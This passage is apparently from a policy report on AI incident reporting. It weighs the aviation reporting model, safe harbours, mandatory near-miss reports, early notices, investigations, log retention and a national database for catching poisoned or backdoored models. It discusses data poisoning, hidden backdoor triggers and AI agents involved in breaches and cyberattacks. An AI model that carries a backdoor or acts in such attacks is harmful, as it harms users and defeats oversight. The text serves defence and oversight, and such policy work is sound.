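| National database | From the report to a record that others can compare | Could connect small oddities at different companies |

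Only the last of these has much chance of revealing poisoning that no company has recognised.

### Confidential reports on the aviation model

People most often propose modeling AI incident reporting on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had.

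NASA also runs a programme for US railways modelled on its aviation reporting programme, but only 23 of 800 railway companies (about 3%) joined, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. A trusted recipient is evidently not enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener, since they compete fiercely and their incidents are spread over many industries. Labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, barely exist in AI.

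Aviation workers also file their own reports, while an AI company would probably put the decision through its legal department. A channel for individual engineers would be closer to the aviation system, and an engineer who suspects that someone tampered with the data behind an oddly behaving model could report it long before the company was ready to. The channel would have to protect engineers from their employers, because fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons individuals don't report. But if engineers stayed anonymous, nobody could ask them for the training data later. MITRE's existing channel for confidential AI reports removes names only after it receives the reports, so MITRE can ask questions if the sender gave a name.

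### Legal protection for early reports

GovAI wants governments to pilot "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes them, along with a kind of bond for companies that make voluntary commitments. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

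The US government has started to move in this direction for cyber threats in general. A memo of 7 December 2026 gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce liability from reporting, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. Officials were mainly worried about attacks that use AI, but the same protection could presumably cover an attack on a company's own model.

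Companies will want to know how long any protection lasts. A 2015 law shielded businesses that shared cyber threat information with the government, but a lawyer would hesitate to rely on it because its protections can expire. Stan reports that Congress let them lapse in January 2026, while Constantin wrote in November that the law would expire in December.

A safe harbour for reports could also end up protecting carelessness. In November the White House's AI task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks, according to LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026). That would protect the conduct itself. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims use all other evidence, including logs, contracts and testimony. A customer whose records leaked could still sue, and the company would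 be no worse off for having reported the leak. Stan's description of the memo suggests broader protection, since a company that reported an incident might also avoid liability for it, but the agencies haven't yet written the rules.

### Compulsory reports of near misses

GovAI proposes requiring developers to report near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are far more common than harmful events, so a system that collects reports only of harm misses most of the chances to learn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for each harmful event.

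Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. A study of US state laws found that where companies had to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. But those reports concerned breaches that had already happened. Most industries keep near-miss reporting voluntary, so there is much less experience to support making it compulsory.

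The Frontier Model Forum argues that reporting should stay voluntary for AI too. It says broad duties would bury the important reports under trivial ones, and companies might stop sharing early warnings if doing so triggered a legal obligation. The forum's members are among the companies that would have to file, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. If there were 20 harmful attacks in a year and 300 near misses for each, an agency would receive 6,000 near-miss reports. If ten of them described a new attack method, and a quick screening caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, staff would have to read about 310 reports closely to find the nine. A small team could manage that, provided the reports contained enough detail for the screening to work.

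Companies may not disclose incidents even when the law requires it, if the requirement is vague or has loopholes. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that defects existed and answered questions in misleading language. One later recalled its vehicles for problems it had denied were safety issues. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. A vague duty to report "AI near misses" would invite the same behaviour, so the law would need to list specific events, such as finding a backdoor in a deployed model.

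On that wording, a developer that found a poisoned model before anyone was hurt would have to report it, which current thresholds mostly don't require. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess less carefully. For example, a developer that never looks for backdoors will have none to report. A near-miss rule would therefore reveal more poisoned models if it also required a minimum amount of testing for poisoning, although even good tests will miss some triggers.

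### A short first notice

A company can report a suspected attack within days, even if confirming it takes weeks. Under a staged system, it sends a brief notice first and adds the cause, damage and remedy later. Wei and Heim think this approach may suit severe AI incidents, and the EU AI Act already allows an incomplete initial report for high-risk systems. Arnold and Llerena favour a simple notice when a full report would distract staff from stopping the attack.

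Starting the reporting deadline at suspicion rather than confirmation could save a lot of time in poisoning cases, which are slow to prove. If a developer first suspected tampering on 1 March and confirmed it on 10 April, a rule allowing 15 days from confirmation would require a report by 25 April. A rule allowing 72 hours from the first reasonable suspicion would require one by 4 March, 52 days sooner, and other companies could then start checking the same data source.

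The Frontier Model Forum points out that if a company has to explain the cause of an incident before it has had time to work it out, its report will be unreliable. That is a good objection to requiring a full report within 72 hours, but a much weaker one to requiring a notice with only the date, the model and what staff saw. False alarms are a more serious problem, because most odd outputs aren't attacks. Companies would need to be able to withdraw a notice without penalty, or they would delay officially acknowledging their suspicions.

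OpenAI's apology for its late warning to Australia suggests that at least one developer accepts the principle of an early notice.

### Independent investigation and preserved logs

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US transport accidents but can't regulate or fine anyone. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, and access to what it learns gives them a reason to cooperate. CSET's design for AI includes a similar independent agency, and GovAI would require an outside investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. In Britain, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed that the government's technology department build its own capacity to investigate.

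GovAI's best evidence comes from the recent agent incidents. Some of the companies, including OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, allowed limited investigations. These produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered, and GovAI attributes those gaps to the investigations' narrow scope. A body with a legal right to request documents could go further. In poisoning cases, it could also compare training data from several developers, which no single company can do.

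However, investigators don't yet have agreed methods for AI incidents. They can inspect a crashed aircraft a month later, but a developer may have changed an AI model several times by then. Investigations are also slow, so the agency would have to issue warnings before finishing one, or they would come too late to stop the next attack.

Requiring companies to keep logs would be an easier first step. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep, and CSET suggests that software could collect technical details automatically. A clear duty to keep records would also stop companies from writing nothing down to avoid lawsuits. GovAI also wants it to be easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. In the Hugging Face case, the public waited five days to learn whose agents were responsible.

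Investigating a poisoning attack requires records that go back far enough. If somebody first uses a backdoor in January and the developer finds it in October, logs kept for six months go back only to April, and the records of the first three months of the attack are gone. The developer would also need to keep old versions of the model and a record of which data each one was trained on. This would cost money, and logs of private conversations are a target for theft. A rule could limit the cost by requiring long storage only for records of data sources and model versions, and a shorter period for what users typed.

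### A national database

Several groups want the US government to run an incident database. The Federation of American Scientists argues that existing collections depend mainly on the media. Dixon and Frase want common minimum requirements that different agencies and organisations could adapt. Reporting would be compulsory for serious incidents and voluntary for others, and members of the public could also submit reports.

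Wei and Heim base the combination on problems with incident reporting in other fields. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. US cybersecurity has the opposite problem, with at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates, so a company under attack can spend its time filling in forms. Wei and Heim describe a simpler arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything from oil spills to railway accidents and passes each to the right agency.

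The database would also need reports from more than one kind of source. In a European survey of people who had problems with consumer products, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Similarly, someone who gets a strange answer from a bank's chatbot will probably tell the bank, not the company that trained the model. In aviation, most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the US regulator through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

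Such a database might be the best chance of catching poisoning that no company has recognised, because somebody could notice that unexplained bugs at several companies involved the same model or data source.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that such a database could burden companies and collect information of little use. He would rather focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. That would mean fewer reports, but it would leave out minor bugs that nobody yet had reason to call critical. A voluntary channel for unexplained behaviour could collect these without forcing companies to report every bug, if companies thought it worth the trouble to use.
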